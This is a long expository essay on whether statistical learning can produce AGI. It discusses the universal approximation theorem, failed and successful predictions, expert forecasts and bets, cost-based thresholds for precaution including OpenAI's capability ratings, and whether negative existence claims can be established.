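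They concede that simulation could be possible in principle even if, as they believe, nobody can obtain the necessary models in practice. That looks like a denial that AGI is feasible, yet they call AGI "mathematically impossible", based on a separate argument about what mathematics can model. Deutsch's principle, even if true, does not establish the weakest of the four claims, that statistical learning could produce some system that would be AGI. Someone who measured a brain and simulated it would not have used statistical learning, because the numbers in the simulation would come from physics and measurement. Optimists still need a reason to think that a trained network could do what the simulation does.

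### The universal approximation theorem

They often find it in a theorem that George Cybenko proved in 1989, and that Kurt Hornik, Maxwell Stinchcombe and Halbert White proved in a more general form the same year. It concerns networks with one hidden layer between the input and the output. Given a list of input numbers *x*, such a network computes

*g*(*x*) = *C* · σ(*Ax* + *b*)

where *A*, *b* and *C* contain the parameters and σ is a fixed function that the network applies to each number in the hidden layer. Let *f* be any continuous function on a closed and bounded set *K* of inputs, and let σ be continuous and not a polynomial. Then for every error ε > 0, however small, there is a network of this form such that

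|*f*(*x*) − *g*(*x*)| < ε for every *x* in *K*.

For example, suppose σ leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. Each unit in the hidden layer can then add one bend to a graph made of straight pieces. The network 0.5 σ(*x*) + σ(*x* − 0.5) uses two units to approximate *x*² between 0 and 1, with an error of at most 0.0625. Ten units can reduce the largest error to 0.0025, and a hundred can reduce it to 0.000025.

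The theorem implies that if intelligent behaviour is a continuous function from what someone has seen and heard to what they do next, some neural network matches it as closely as anyone likes. Landgrebe and Smith accept that the theorem shows that "representational capacity is not the bottleneck". This rebuts the objection that neural networks are too simple to represent some kinds of thought, however large they grow.

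However, the theorem only shows that a suitable network exists. It doesn't limit how large the network must be, or show that training on a finite amount of data will find the right parameters. In Marcus's experiment with binary numbers, some setting of the parameters would have copied every number correctly, but training on even numbers did not find it. Turing described a harder case, a small program he had written for the Manchester computer that took a sixteen-figure number and replied with another within two seconds. He defied anyone to learn enough from its replies to predict the reply to a number they had not tried. The theorem implies that some network gives the same replies as Turing's program, but that would not have helped anyone find that network.

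The theorem also covers only inputs inside the set *K*. A network that approximates the kettle's boiling time perfectly for 0.5 to 1.5 litres of water may be badly wrong at 2 litres. Landgrebe and Smith argue that living things deal with open and shifting situations, where no such set is available, and they doubt that there is a stable function to approximate.

Some believers in scaling are also unimpressed by this kind of theorem. In *The Scaling Hypothesis*, a long defence of scaling prompted by the release of GPT-3 in 2020, the pseudonymous essayist Gwern remarks that plenty of algorithms can solve every problem in theory, but some would need a computer bigger than the universe.

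But a failed attempt at training a network does not show that training can't succeed. The computer scientist Peter Norvig recalls that when he was a graduate student at Berkeley around 1981, a visit from the neural network researcher Geoffrey Hinton inspired him and his friends to build a network. They ran it on a real problem overnight and then for another day. It still had not settled on an answer, so they gave up and went back to systems based on hand-coded knowledge. Gwern estimates that a graphics chip from 2020 could do the same amount of computing as that run in 0.8 milliseconds.

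### Things that machines were never going to do

Since theory does not settle what training can find, optimists often appeal to experience. Yann LeCun, another pioneer of deep learning, told the Heidelberg audience that people had often claimed deep learning could not do various things, and that most of these claims had turned out to be false after a few more years of work.

An early example is the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter's 1979 prediction that any program able to beat a chess grandmaster would also be able to decide that chess was boring and that it would rather write poetry. In 1997 IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, but it could not play draughts. Hofstadter was wrong about what chess required. But his mistake is awkward for optimists to cite, because Deep Blue also showed that a machine can do something that seemed to need general intelligence without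 having any.

The clearest case is a bet from June 2022. Image generators could then draw an astronaut, a fox and some lipstick, but they tended to put the lipstick on the astronaut when the user had asked for it on the fox. Alexander thought that better models would soon fix this. Vitor, a reader, called him naive and said that truly solving the problem seemed "AI-complete", meaning about as hard as building a general intelligence. They agreed on five image descriptions. One asked for a library scene in stained glass, in which a raven holding a key sits on a woman's shoulder. Alexander would win $100 if, by June 2025, the best available model could get at least three of the five right in every detail, with ten attempts at each. The best model in June 2022 managed none. Alexander reports in *Now I Really Won That AI Bet* that a model managed two in January 2024, and that ChatGPT 4o managed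 all five on 1 June 2025. Gwern, the judge they had chosen, agreed that Alexander had won.

*GPT-4 solves Gary Marcus-induced flubs* reports that GPT-4 also solved fifteen of Marcus's own problems that GPT-3 had failed. The psychologist Steven Pinker, who like Marcus doubted that this approach would lead to general intelligence, admitted that such networks had proved his intuitions about their abilities wrong. But in *Will future deep learning models with more parameters and trained on more*, he warned against mistaking that for "a path toward omniscience and omnipotence".

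Alexander concludes that every time people have said an AI could never do something without real understanding, better pattern matching has done it. Gwern makes a similar charge against the eminent researchers who argued between 2014 and 2016 that brute force could not work. However, he names few of them and quotes hardly any of their predictions, so it is difficult to check how many claimed a permanent barrier.

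A record of this kind is biased against critics, because a prediction that something will never happen can be proved false but never proved true. If critics have made a hundred such predictions and machines have refuted thirty, the critics were wrong in every settled case, even if the other seventy predictions are correct. Predictions with a date are more useful because either side can win, and including them makes the optimists' record less impressive. Alexander announced in September 2022 that he had won the bet after three months, but the professional raters who checked the pictures gave him one out of five. Forecasters on the prediction site Metaculus were later 90 per cent confident that a model would win the bet during 2023 (*In 2023, will an image model win Scott Alexander’s bet on compositionality*, 2022), but none did.

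Some predicted limits also held. In June 1999 the computer scientist Jim Gray joked that, judging by their hardware, supercomputers ought to be nearing human intelligence any day. Since they plainly were not, he concluded that "we are missing something very fundamental", and said, correctly, that the software of the time was not on track to pass Turing's test within a decade. In March 2022 Marcus declared that deep learning was "hitting a wall". Obsolete's *Is Deep Learning Actually Hitting a Wall?* notes that by November 2024 even Ilya Sutskever, perhaps the most influential champion of scaling, had acknowledged that the gains were levelling off. Willison (2024), summarising an essay by three AI researchers, mentions the lack of a convincing leap in the two years after GPT-4. Marcus claimed vindication in *Five ways in which the last 3 months*.

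He had a good case about larger models and more text, but developers then made progress with reinforcement learning and longer thinking time. A real limit on one method may not limit the whole approach. Niels Bohr's opinion about uranium is a useful comparison. Edward Teller, whom Gwern quotes, remembered Bohr telling physicists in 1939 that nobody could separate the rare kind of uranium needed for a bomb without turning the whole country into a factory. Years later, at Los Alamos, Bohr told Teller that this prediction had been right, because the Americans had done just that.

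Turing's warning about small samples also applies to the optimists. The tasks in their record are mostly ones that a critic could describe in a sentence and a judge could check in a few minutes. Marcus, in *Scott Alexander’s Misleading Victory Lap*, adds that developers can train a model on any prompt that has been public for three years. When he asked the winning model for five new characters, including a five-legged dog and a doctor carrying a bicycle with no wheels, it failed four times in a row. He predicts that such failures will still be easy to find at the end of 2027. For now, the record is a good reason to give little weight to someone's feeling that a machine could never do a particular thing, but it is much weaker evidence about jobs that take months and have no clear score.

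### Naming the missing ingredient

Optimists sometimes make their demand by asking what statistical learning is missing if it cannot get to AGI. Gwern asks people who are sure that AGI is not coming in the next few decades, "What specific task, what specific number, would convince you otherwise?" The computer scientist Scott Aaronson asked Marcus to name tasks that a future GPT-10 would still do badly without any new ideas.

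Marcus said he would post a video admitting he was wrong if GPT-10 were simply a larger GPT-3 and could read whole novels, watch whole films and answer subtle questions about the characters and their motives. In *Does AI really need a paradigm shift?*, he also says he thinks AI still lacks the ability to build long-term models of a changing world, keep them in a reliable memory and reason about them. He gave a 90 per cent chance that AGI would need a fundamental change of approach, and an 80 per cent chance that it would need symbol manipulation. Alexander's figures were 60 and 34 per cent. Both therefore thought a fundamental change was more likely than not, and they disagreed mainly about whether it would involve symbols.

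Marcus's test may never take place in the form he described. Developers have changed how they train their models, given them tools, and let them use more computation before answering, so nobody is likely to build a GPT-10 that differs from GPT-3 only in size. If a modern system passes, Marcus can attribute its success to these changes rather than to its size.

Other critics cannot name a missing ingredient. Their failure is some evidence that nothing is missing, but its strength depends on how likely they would be to identify an ingredient if there were one. Suppose the chance that something is missing starts at 50 per cent. If critics would have had a 90 per cent chance of identifying it by now, their failure should lower that figure to about 9 per cent. If general intelligence is so poorly understood that they would have had only a 20 per cent chance, the figure should fall only to about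 44 per cent. The second assumption seems much closer to the truth. Critics could be right that something is missing without being able to name it, just as ships' surgeons knew that something was wrong with a diet of biscuit and salt meat long before chemists isolated vitamin C.

The surgeons had a reliable symptom, though, and critics of AI may not. Marcus treats absurd mistakes as a sign that a model lacks an understanding of the world. Alexander put the questions Marcus had used on GPT-3 to a five-year-old, who got 73 per cent right against the model's 63. One child is a small sample, but nobody would conclude from her mistakes that she was missing a part of her brain. A better symptom would be a kind of failure that stayed the same as models got more data, more computing power and better training. A critic who found such a failure would give the other side something to answer, even if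 the critic could not explain it.

To show that statistical learning cannot produce AGI, the critic would also have to show that no amount of training could supply what is missing. Gray was right in 1999 that something fundamental was missing, but according to Gwern it was mostly access to computing power, because nobody would let researchers tie up a supercomputer for years while they got neural networks to work.

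## The view that probabilities and stakes should replace a fixed burden

Each side can make a demand that the other cannot meet. Optimists cannot point to an AGI that everyone accepts as one, and critics cannot inspect every system that anyone will ever train. Whichever side bears the burden therefore loses by default, though the evidence is the same. Some philosophers and psychologists conclude that a burden of proof is the wrong tool here. They would have people say how probable they think AGI is, give their reasons and change the number when new evidence comes in, and would apply a standard of proof only when somebody has to act.

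### Where an unequal burden belongs

The psychologists Ulrike Hahn and Mike Oaksford argued for this view in 2007. A court has to convict or acquit, so it needs a rule for when doubt remains. Ordinary argument often ends without a decision. Its purpose may only be to change someone's confidence in a claim, in which case that confidence need not pass a threshold such as "beyond reasonable doubt". A reader whose estimate of the chance of AGI by 2040 rises from 10 to 30 per cent has learned something, even without proof.

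Hahn and Oaksford called the spread of legal burdens into everyday argument a "hasty transference" and blamed Whately for it, according to *Burdens Of Persuasion And Proof In Everyday Argumentation*. They drew on Gaskins, who complained in 1992 that people in public debate increasingly treated an opponent's failure to refute them as proof of their own case. Both sides in the AGI dispute sometimes argue this way.

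*Burdens Of Persuasion And Proof In Everyday Argumentation* defends the legal model with the full version of Wigmore's example, in which a third person advises an investor against putting money into an owner's property. The investor will not pay while in doubt, so the adviser can win without saying anything, much as a defendant can. But the investor has to decide what to do with the money, so the case resembles a trial in the respect that Hahn and Oaksford thought important. The example doesn't show that two people who merely wonder whether the property is profitable need a default answer.

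Dare and Kingsbury (2008) argue in *Putting the Burden of Proof in Its Place* that the important question is whether people are mainly trying to find the truth. In a formal debate they are not. A judge may penalise a team's factual error only if the other team points it out, which would be an absurd rule if the aim were to find the right answer. Courts also put other aims ahead of finding the truth. When New Zealand police found marijuana in Chris Fowlie's pocket, the judge ruled the search unreasonable, excluded the evidence and dismissed the charge.

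Safety can justify an unequal burden of proof too. A handyman arrives to clean the gutters, finds his ladder too short and asks whether the owner's is safe. The owner has to assure him that it is, partly because the owner is the one making the claim, but also because a fall would be so much worse than a dirty gutter that both should prefer to err on the side of caution.

Dare and Kingsbury argue that when people want the truth, everyone normally has to give reasons. They use stomach ulcers to illustrate the danger of a default position. In the early 1980s, doctors believed that excess acid caused ulcers. Barry Marshall and Robin Warren began reporting in 1983 that a bacterium was responsible, but an Australian conference rejected Marshall's study, one of only eight it turned down out of 67. In 1988, the two ran a double-blind trial of antibiotics that clearly showed the bacterium's role.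 The US National Institutes of Health did not accept antibiotics as the standard treatment until 1994.

The doctors' prescriptions may have been easier to defend than their beliefs. The existing drugs healed about 95 per cent of ulcers within weeks and were very safe, while the antibiotics had side effects. A doctor could reasonably have thought the bacterial theory probable and still waited for more evidence before changing the treatment.

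On this view, both sides of a debate bear the same burden of proof. Someone who defends an established theory often has less work to do because others have already gathered most of the evidence needed. Neither side in the AGI dispute can claim that advantage, since the experts disagree.

Dare and Kingsbury allow some exceptions where an unequal burden helps people find the truth. Most countries make taxpayers prove their own income, because taxpayers have the records. The same reasoning would put the burden on AI companies for claims about their own models, such as whether the training data included the test questions. It would not settle who has to prove that AGI is possible, because no company has records that answer that question.

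Part of the remaining disagreement may come from using "burden" for two different obligations. *Burdens of proof and the case for unevenness* (Aijaz, McKeown-Green and Webster, 2013) separates an attitudinal burden, the obligation to have enough evidence for a proposition, from a dialectical burden, the obligation to argue for it. If an engineer privately thinks AGI is likely, she needs evidence for that belief, but she does not have to argue for it with every stranger who doubts it.

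### Forecasts and a bet

The Forecasting Research Institute regularly surveys a panel of AI experts and "superforecasters", people with exceptionally good forecasting records. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), its June report on one of these surveys, defines AGI as a commercially available system that meets two conditions. In every mainly non-physical occupation, it must outperform a professional at the 90th percentile on at least 90 per cent of the economically useful non-physical tasks. It must also cost no more than five times as much to run as the equivalent human labour.

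The median expert gave an 80 per cent chance that most of the panel would agree, before 2100, that such a system existed. Assuming that happened, the median expert gave a 25 per cent chance that it would happen by 2039, 50 per cent by 2050 and 75 per cent by 2065. The superforecasters also gave 80 per cent, with a median year of 2047. Because these years are conditional on AGI arriving this century, someone who held all the median expert's views would give AGI a 40 per cent chance (0.8 × 0.5) of arriving by 2050 and a 20 per cent chance by 2039.

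The panel's ratings also show how much its members updated their views. They rated AI's likely impact by 2040 twice, nine months apart, on a ten-point scale where credit cards are a 7, electricity an 8 and agriculture a 9. Among people who answered both times, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89.

One of the panel's shorter-term forecasts can already be compared with results. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, measures the length of software task that a model completes 80 per cent of the time, based on how long a human expert would need. The median expert expected the best figure at the end of 2026 to be 3.4 hours. Before the survey closed in May, METR had already reported 3.1 hours for an early version of Anthropic's Mythos. This suggests the experts expected too little progress in 2026, although it is much weaker evidence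 about 2050.

Metaculus' *When will the first general AI system be devised* (2020) has collected forecasts from the public for six years. When 1,741 people had answered, their median was July 2032. Together they gave a 25 per cent chance to dates before late November 2027, 25 per cent to dates after December 2041, and only 1.4 per cent to dates after 2199. A related question by Anthony (2020) had a median of June 2033 in late 2025. Longterm Wiki's copy of the original question showed September 2032 in mid-March 2026.

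A single forecaster can do the same thing more simply. *Will scaling work?* (Patel, 2023) staged a debate between two invented characters, Believer and Skeptic. Skeptic argued that a model able to write a scientific paper would need 100,000 times more data than seemed to be available, and that nobody had shown that reinforcement learning could add to a model's underlying abilities. Believer replied that performance had improved steadily as computing power grew by eight orders of magnitude, and that models could learn from data they generated themselves.

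Patel, a podcaster, then gave his own view. He put 70 per cent on scaling, better algorithms and better hardware leading to AGI by 2040, and 30 per cent on Skeptic being right that language models and anything like them would fail. These add up to 100 per cent, which leaves out other outcomes, such as the same methods succeeding in 2045. But people can update a probability like this after later events. Suppose someone who shared Patel's 70 per cent thinks developers' progress since then with reinforcement learning was twice as probable if Believer was right as if Skeptic was. Their odds for Believer would rise from 7:3 to 14:3, a probability of about 82 per cent.

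Forecasters can also predict narrower events. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), part of a series of regular revisions, forecasts when an "Automated Coder" will arrive. This is an AI so useful for coding that the leading AI company would sooner fire its human software engineers than do without it. The latest dates are slightly earlier than before.

A bet makes it costly to state a probability that one does not believe. In 2002 Mitch Kapor, founder of the software company Lotus, bet the inventor Ray Kurzweil that no machine would pass a Turing test by 2029. Each put up $10,000 for charity, under rules that include two-hour interviews. Manifold's *AGI When?*, a prediction market, offers their bet as one possible standard for AGI. It notes that, when the market opened, Metaculus forecasters gave a machine about an 88 per cent chance of passing before 2030.

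Neither Kapor nor Kurzweil had to prove anything before betting, but their bet still has a default, because Kapor wins if nobody ever runs the test. The bet is also weak evidence of how confident they were. At equal stakes, Kapor only had to think his side more likely than not, so he would have made the same bet whether he was 55 or 99 per cent confident.

### An argument over one in a thousand

In 2025 an author on the Effective Altruism Forum gave AGI "significantly less than a 0.1% chance" of arriving by 2032, and was more than 95 per cent confident in that estimate. The author compared it to the chance that Jill Stein, a minor-party candidate, would win the American presidency in 2028. The author defined AGI as a system that could learn from as few examples as a person and was at least as reliable, adaptable and creative. The author thought that language models would not produce AGI and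 that some other approach eventually would. Even if someone discovered that approach soon, the author thought it "extremely unlikely" to produce AGI by 2032.

A commenter objected to that last step. Someone in 2018 might have predicted that an approach that existed only in a paper or two would, within seven years, attract hundreds of billions of dollars and solve new problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad. Most people would have called that extremely unlikely too, yet language models did it. The commenter concluded that the author should have "wider error bars", meaning a broader range of plausible dates.

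The author answered that the example did not help, since seven years of language models had not produced AGI. The commenter replied that this supported only the much weaker claim that seven years might not be enough, whereas the author had said that seven years would almost certainly not be enough. Some things in AI take less than seven years and others take more, so the commenter would start at about a 50 per cent chance of going from obscure papers to AGI in that time.

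The author then accepted that the low figure was an intuition from watching the field, and offered an example of slower progress. Researchers had the basic method for training neural networks in 1970, but no network showed what the method could do with images until 2011. The author also cited David Deutsch's argument that nobody can predict the content of new science without creating it, and called guessing at such probabilities nearly pointless. That argument counts against the author's own number, because we can't be sure the chance is below one in a thousand if we can't tell how soon a new idea will arrive or how much it will achieve.

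The author's stated confidence causes another problem. Suppose the author is 96 per cent sure that the chance is below 0.1 per cent, and thinks the chance is 10 per cent if this is wrong. The second possibility alone contributes 0.04 × 10 per cent, or 0.4 per cent, which is four times the author's limit. To keep the total below 0.1 per cent, the author would have to be more than 99 per cent sure, or think that the chance would be much lower than 10 per cent if the estimate were wrong.

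The commenter did not think AGI was about to arrive either. The commenter's median date was somewhat later than 2032, and they also believed that language models would never become AGI. If the two sides had argued about who bore the burden of proof, they might never have noticed how much they agreed on. They disagreed about how quickly an undiscovered method could develop, and history offers at least some evidence about that.

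### What a number can hide

Critics of this approach answer that a probability looks more precise than the thinking behind it. It can hide differences in how AGI is defined. The Metaculus median is about 18 years earlier than the expert panel's, but the two forecasts concern different machines. Metaculus requires a two-hour adversarial Turing test and some robotic skill. The panel's definition excludes physical work but requires a system that outperforms excellent professionals in every other occupation at a limited price. A forecaster could give both answers without contradiction. The Forecasting Research Institute's own article uses yet another definition in a footnote, where AGI is a system that beats the top human performance on the vast majority of non-physical work tasks.

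An average can also conceal disagreement. Ten experts who each give AGI a 50 per cent chance produce the same average as five who are certain it is coming and five who are certain it is not. A median doesn't show how uncertain each expert is or how much the experts disagree. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) found that these two sources each accounted for about half of the variation in the panel's forecasts across all questions.

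Small changes to a question can greatly change the answers. In 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute asked people how likely humanity was to go extinct by 2100. The median was 5 per cent among those who answered in percentages, but 1 in 15 million among those who answered in the form "1 in X" after seeing examples such as the chance of being struck by lightning. The institute later gave a panel three scenarios for AI in 2030 and asked what share of panellists would eventually choose each as the best match. Its report first presented the answers as probabilities, although predicting that a candidate will get 55 per cent of the vote is different from giving her a 55 per cent chance of winning. The institute corrected the wording after readers objected.

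The most serious objection is that using probabilities doesn't settle what estimate people should start from. A sceptic who began at 1 in 1,000 and an engineer who began at 1 in 5 would still be far apart after stating their numbers. But words such as "unproven" and "inevitable" hide the same differences and are harder to check. When two people give numbers for a defined event, others can at least ask which assumption separates them and what each expects to see next year.

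### How probable is probable enough

The commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum also objected to people who ignore a danger because it may never happen. Nobody should leave a space heater beside the curtains just because a fire isn't guaranteed. To decide how large a chance is worth acting on, one has to compare the harm of acting needlessly with the harm of failing to act.

Let *p* be the probability that a claim is true. Acting on it when it is false has a needless cost, *C*₁. Failing to act when it is true costs *C*₂. Counting only the cost of mistakes, the expected costs are

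acting: (1 − *p*) × *C*₁

not acting: *p* × *C*₂

Acting is better when (1 − *p*)*C*₁ is less than *pC*₂. Adding *pC*₁ to both sides gives *C*₁ < *p*(*C*₁ + *C*₂), and therefore

*p* > *C*₁ / (*C*₁ + *C*₂)

If acting needlessly causes a loss of 1 and wrongly failing to act causes a loss of 9, the threshold for acting is a 10 per cent probability that action is needed. At 20 per cent, the expected loss is 0.8 for acting and 1.8 for not acting. At 5 per cent, it is 0.95 for acting and 0.45 for not acting, so it is better to wait.

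The rule can also justify very demanding standards. Dare and Kingsbury quote the saying that it is better for a hundred guilty people to go free than for one innocent person to go to jail. If a wrongful conviction is a hundred times as bad as a wrongful acquittal, a jury should convict only when the probability of guilt is above 100/101, or about 99 per cent.

The same forecast can reasonably lead a person to act differently when the stakes differ. A person who gives AGI by 2050 a 40 per cent chance should support a modest programme to prepare for it if being unprepared would be nine times as bad as preparing needlessly, because the threshold is then 10 per cent. But if losing her pension would be nine times as bad as missing the profit, she should not put all of it into companies that will fail without AGI, because the threshold for that is 90 per cent. For either choice, she doesn't need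 to decide whether anyone has "proved" that AGI is coming.

The stakes are often harder to estimate than the probability. McBurney and Parsons (2001), in *Determining Error Bounds for Hypothesis Tests in Risk Assessment*, point out that regulators tend to borrow the default error rates of scientific tests because the likelihood and consequences of each mistake are difficult to quantify. They argue that these defaults may suit science, but that using them everywhere in risk regulation is not necessarily rational. A laboratory that accepts a 5 per cent chance of a false alarm in every experiment has not considered how much harm a missed danger would do.

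### OpenAI's precautionary ratings

OpenAI has made several decisions of this kind about its models. Its Preparedness Framework, a set of internal rules on dangerous capabilities, requires stronger safeguards for a model that reaches a level called High, and still stronger ones at Critical. In July 2025 the company released ChatGPT agent, which could carry out tasks on a computer, and treated it as High in biology and chemistry. OpenAI said it had no definitive evidence that the model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm, which was the test for that level, but had chosen to be cautious. In February 2026 it also treated GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model, as High in cybersecurity as a precaution, according to the model's system card.

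On 7 August 2026, OpenAI said it "cannot rule out" that its unreleased model GPT-6 Astra had reached the Critical level in cybersecurity. Reuters reported that the company had paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stronger controls. On 1 September, OpenAI confirmed in *Path to Astra* that Astra was its first model at that level.

In each case, anyone who wanted to launch the model with weaker safeguards had to show that the danger was improbable enough, while people who were worried about the model did not have to prove that it was dangerous. Under the formula, that can be sensible. If the loss from the safeguards and delay is 1 and the loss from the harm they would prevent is 9, a probability of harm above 10 per cent justifies them, and a company could easily arrive at a probability that high long before its tests were conclusive.

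One outcome, such as the confirmation in September, cannot show whether the August decision was right. If a company acts on warnings whose probability is just above a 10 per cent threshold, it should expect nearly nine in ten of them to be false. A fair test would look at many such decisions, and OpenAI has made only a few. The ratings also concern particular dangerous abilities, which a model could have without being AGI, so they are evidence about how to act under uncertainty but hardly any evidence about whether statistical learning can produce AGI.

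"Cannot rule out" is also too weak a standard on its own. It justifies action only when it means that the probability is above the threshold. OpenAI had test results that made the Critical level a serious possibility. But nobody can strictly rule out that next year's weather model will be able to commit fraud, and no one should add safeguards for that.

### Whether precaution can justify anything

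Critics of precaution worry that the threshold can fall almost to zero. If *C*₂ is a million times *C*₁, a probability of one in a million is enough to justify precaution, and nobody can show that a future technology is safer than that. Anyone who imagines a large enough disaster can then demand almost any measure, and opponents can never meet their burden of proof.

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor resist this kind of reasoning in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They expect AI to change society over decades, as electricity did, and regard catastrophe from a misaligned superintelligence as a speculative risk, meaning that people do not know whether the risk is above zero. They would rather reduce that uncertainty and make society more resilient, which would help whether or not the pessimists are right. They oppose attempts to keep powerful AI in a few hands, partly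 because doing so would create single points of failure.

The formula can account for that last objection. If restricting AI creates dangers of its own, they belong in *C*₁, and the threshold rises. *C*₂ should also include only the harm that the measure would actually prevent. Suppose a disaster would cause 9 units of harm, but a proposed ban would stop it only one time in three. The ban would then prevent 3 units of harm on average, and the threshold rises from 10 per cent to 25.

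The formula can support opposite policies, depending on which harms are left out. Someone who fears AGI can enter human extinction as the harm of failing to stop it. Someone who expects AGI to cure most diseases can enter the deaths that a delay would cause, and conclude that governments must hurry. Both can then find that a tiny probability is enough to justify their policy. Narayanan and Kapoor are right to distrust an argument that works equally well for either conclusion.

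Their objection is much weaker against precautions that require little sacrifice and are easy to reverse. Moving the heater takes no real effort, and a company can lift limits on a model once tests show that it is harmless. A permanent worldwide ban on training large models would require far more sacrifice and be much harder to undo, so anyone who proposes one needs to show a higher probability of disaster and provide good evidence that the ban would work.

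## Whether a negative existence claim can be established

Comparing harms still requires a probability, and critics could bring that probability close to zero by showing that no statistical learning system will ever be AGI. People on both sides often assume this is impossible to show, because "you can't prove a negative". The journalist Tom Standage defended the saying in 2011 in *You can show something is definitely dangerous, but not definitely safe*. He complained of constant demands that a technology be "proven to do no harm", which he thought as impossible as proving that there are no black swans.

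The philosopher Steven Hales (2005), in *You Can Prove a Negative*, calls the widespread belief that negatives can't be proved "flatly, 100% wrong". Anyone who can prove a statement, he points out, can also prove that it is not false, which is a negative. And anyone who proved that negatives can't be proved would have proved a negative, so the belief would be false. These arguments refute only a loosely worded slogan. Standage was discussing a narrower claim, that nothing of a certain kind exists, and whether anyone can establish that depends on the kind of thing and the method.

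### Complete searches and contradictions

The easiest way to establish a negative existence claim is to look everywhere the thing could be. *You look but do not find* (Brown and Key, 2019) gives the example of someone who thinks she left her keys on a bookshelf, sees only books there and concludes that the keys are somewhere else. Mathematicians can prove that there is no prime between 89 and 97 in the same way, by checking every number in between: 90, 92, 94 and 96 are even, 91 is 7 × 13, 93 is 3 × 31 and 95 is 5 × 19.

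Showing by search that something does not exist requires a full list of places to look. *How Convinced Should We Be by Negative Evidence?* (Hahn, Oaksford and Bayindir, 2005) borrows an example from Walton about the 13:00 train from London to Newcastle. If the timetable does not mention Hatfield, a passenger can infer that the train does not stop there, but only because timetables list every stop.

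When the candidates are infinite in number, a proof can still cover them all by using something they have in common. The classic example is the proof that no fraction has a square equal to 2. Suppose there were one, and write it in lowest terms as *p*/*q*, so that *p* and *q* are not both even. Then

*p*² = 2*q*²

so *p*² is even, and *p* must be even too, because the square of an odd number is odd. Write *p* as 2*r*. Then 4*r*² = 2*q*², so *q*² = 2*r*² and *q* is even as well. That contradicts the choice of lowest terms, so there is no such fraction.

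The proof that no fraction squares to 2 relies on the fact that every fraction can be written in lowest terms, so nobody had to try the fractions one by one. The proof that dominoes cannot exactly cover a chessboard missing two opposite corners works the same way, since every domino covers one square of each colour, whatever the arrangement.

### When a failed search counts as evidence

Most negative claims about the world allow neither method. Hales argues that unicorns never existed because they would have left evidence in the fossil record, and there is none. The argument is valid, but its first premise is doubtful because most animals leave no fossils. Hales admits that he has only asserted his premises, but replies that if every premise needed its own proof, nobody could prove anything, positive or negative.

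Hales also considers a believer in Bigfoot who answers every failed search by saying the creature may be in the next stand of trees. The believer is right that the search leaves some doubt, but so does any argument from experience, including the argument that the sun will rise tomorrow. Hales sees no reason to demand certainty only from people who deny things.

Probabilities show how much a failed search is worth. Let *h* be the probability, before the search, that the thing exists, and let *m* be the chance that the search would miss it if it did. If the search never reports something that isn't there, Bayes' rule gives

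P(exists | nothing found) = *mh* / (*mh* + 1 − *h*)

Suppose the probability *h* that an instance exists is 0.5 before any search. If a search that would miss a real instance 30 per cent of the time finds nothing, the probability falls to 0.15/0.65, or about 0.23. If the search would miss it 95 per cent of the time, the probability falls only to 0.475/0.975, or about 0.49, so finding nothing should hardly change anyone's mind.

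Repeating a search helps if the attempts are independent. Three failures of the better search would reduce the probability to about 0.03, and ten failures of the worse one would reduce it to about 0.37. But ten visits to the same wood at noon are not independent, because they would all miss an animal that comes out only at night.

Brown and Key's example of a good search is the hunt for Vulcan, a planet that some astronomers thought was disturbing Mercury's orbit. Telescopes had a fair chance of showing a planet that large, so failing to find it was strong evidence against its existence. Einstein's theory of gravity later explained the orbit without such a planet. The coelacanth is an example of a bad search. Because scientists knew this fish only from fossils, they thought it had died out about 65 million years ago, until a fisherman caught one in 1938. They could easily have missed it in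 the deep ocean.

The philosopher Elliott Sober (2009), in *Absence of Evidence and Evidence of Absence*, uses fossils to compare the evidence gained from finding something with the evidence gained from failing to find it. Suppose an intermediate form between two species certainly existed if they share an ancestor and had a 10 per cent chance of existing if they do not, and that palaeontologists find one in a hundred of the forms that existed. A find is then ten times as probable if the species share an ancestor (0.01 against 0.001), while a failure to find one is almost equally probable either way (0.99 against 0.999). Because finding the fossil would support common ancestry, not finding it must count against common ancestry, but in this case only very slightly.

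Brewer, in *When Should Absence of Evidence Be Evidence of Absence?*, objects to the view that absence is evidence only when scientists strongly expect to find something. Researchers who study the distant past rarely have such expectations, but they still use absence as evidence. Brewer thinks they are justified because doing so leads them to investigate related hypotheses, such as what might have destroyed the evidence. The formula also lets absence count as evidence when the expectation is low, although the evidence is then weaker. It is compatible with Brewer's advice to find out why the search failed.

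### The argument from ignorance

Textbooks call it a fallacy to argue that something is true because nobody has proved it false, or false because nobody has proved it true. In *A Bayesian approach to the argument from ignorance*, Oaksford and Hahn (2004) reply that the textbook examples are weak cases of a form of argument that can be strong. "Ghosts exist, because nobody has proven that they don't" is a bad argument, but "This drug is safe, because no one has found any side effects" can be a good one if the trials were large enough to find them.

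Hahn and colleagues tested whether people recognise such differences. They gave 73 students and staff at Cardiff University short dialogues on subjects such as privatising public transport and asked them to rate, from 0 to 10, how convinced the listener should be. Arguments for a claim averaged 4.53 and arguments against it 4.27. The reliability of the source mattered much more, as arguments from good sources averaged 5.58 and those from poor sources 3.21.

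The ghost argument is also unusual in moving from a missing denial to a positive conclusion. Hahn and colleagues show that even this kind of inference can work. Suppose someone organising a staff picnic reports that Smith "hasn't said that he's not coming". If everyone has replied, Smith is coming, but the remark is worthless if nobody has. Otherwise, its value depends on how many people have replied.

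Optimists argue from a lack of evidence when they say that AGI must be possible because nobody has proved that a barrier exists. This argument would be strong if mathematicians had a mature theory of what training can and cannot find, and had looked thoroughly for barriers. They have no such theory yet, so the lack of a proof is only weak evidence that no barrier exists.

Critics often argue that AGI must be impossible because nobody has built it. The strength of this argument depends on how likely it was that someone would have built AGI by now if statistical learning could produce it. The failure to build it so far can therefore be strong evidence to someone who expected early success but weak evidence to someone who always expected a long wait.

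### A search without an end

Testing more models cannot prove that no statistical learning system will ever be AGI, because that claim covers methods that nobody has invented. Most new models also resemble earlier ones, so their failures add less evidence than independent tests would.

Turing made a similar point in 1950 about another negative claim, that no complete set of laws describes how people behave. He wrote that scientific observation is the only way to find such laws, and that he knew of no circumstances in which we could say, "We have searched enough. There are no such laws." His example was a small program he had written for the Manchester computer. It followed exact laws, but someone who studied only its replies might never have discovered them.

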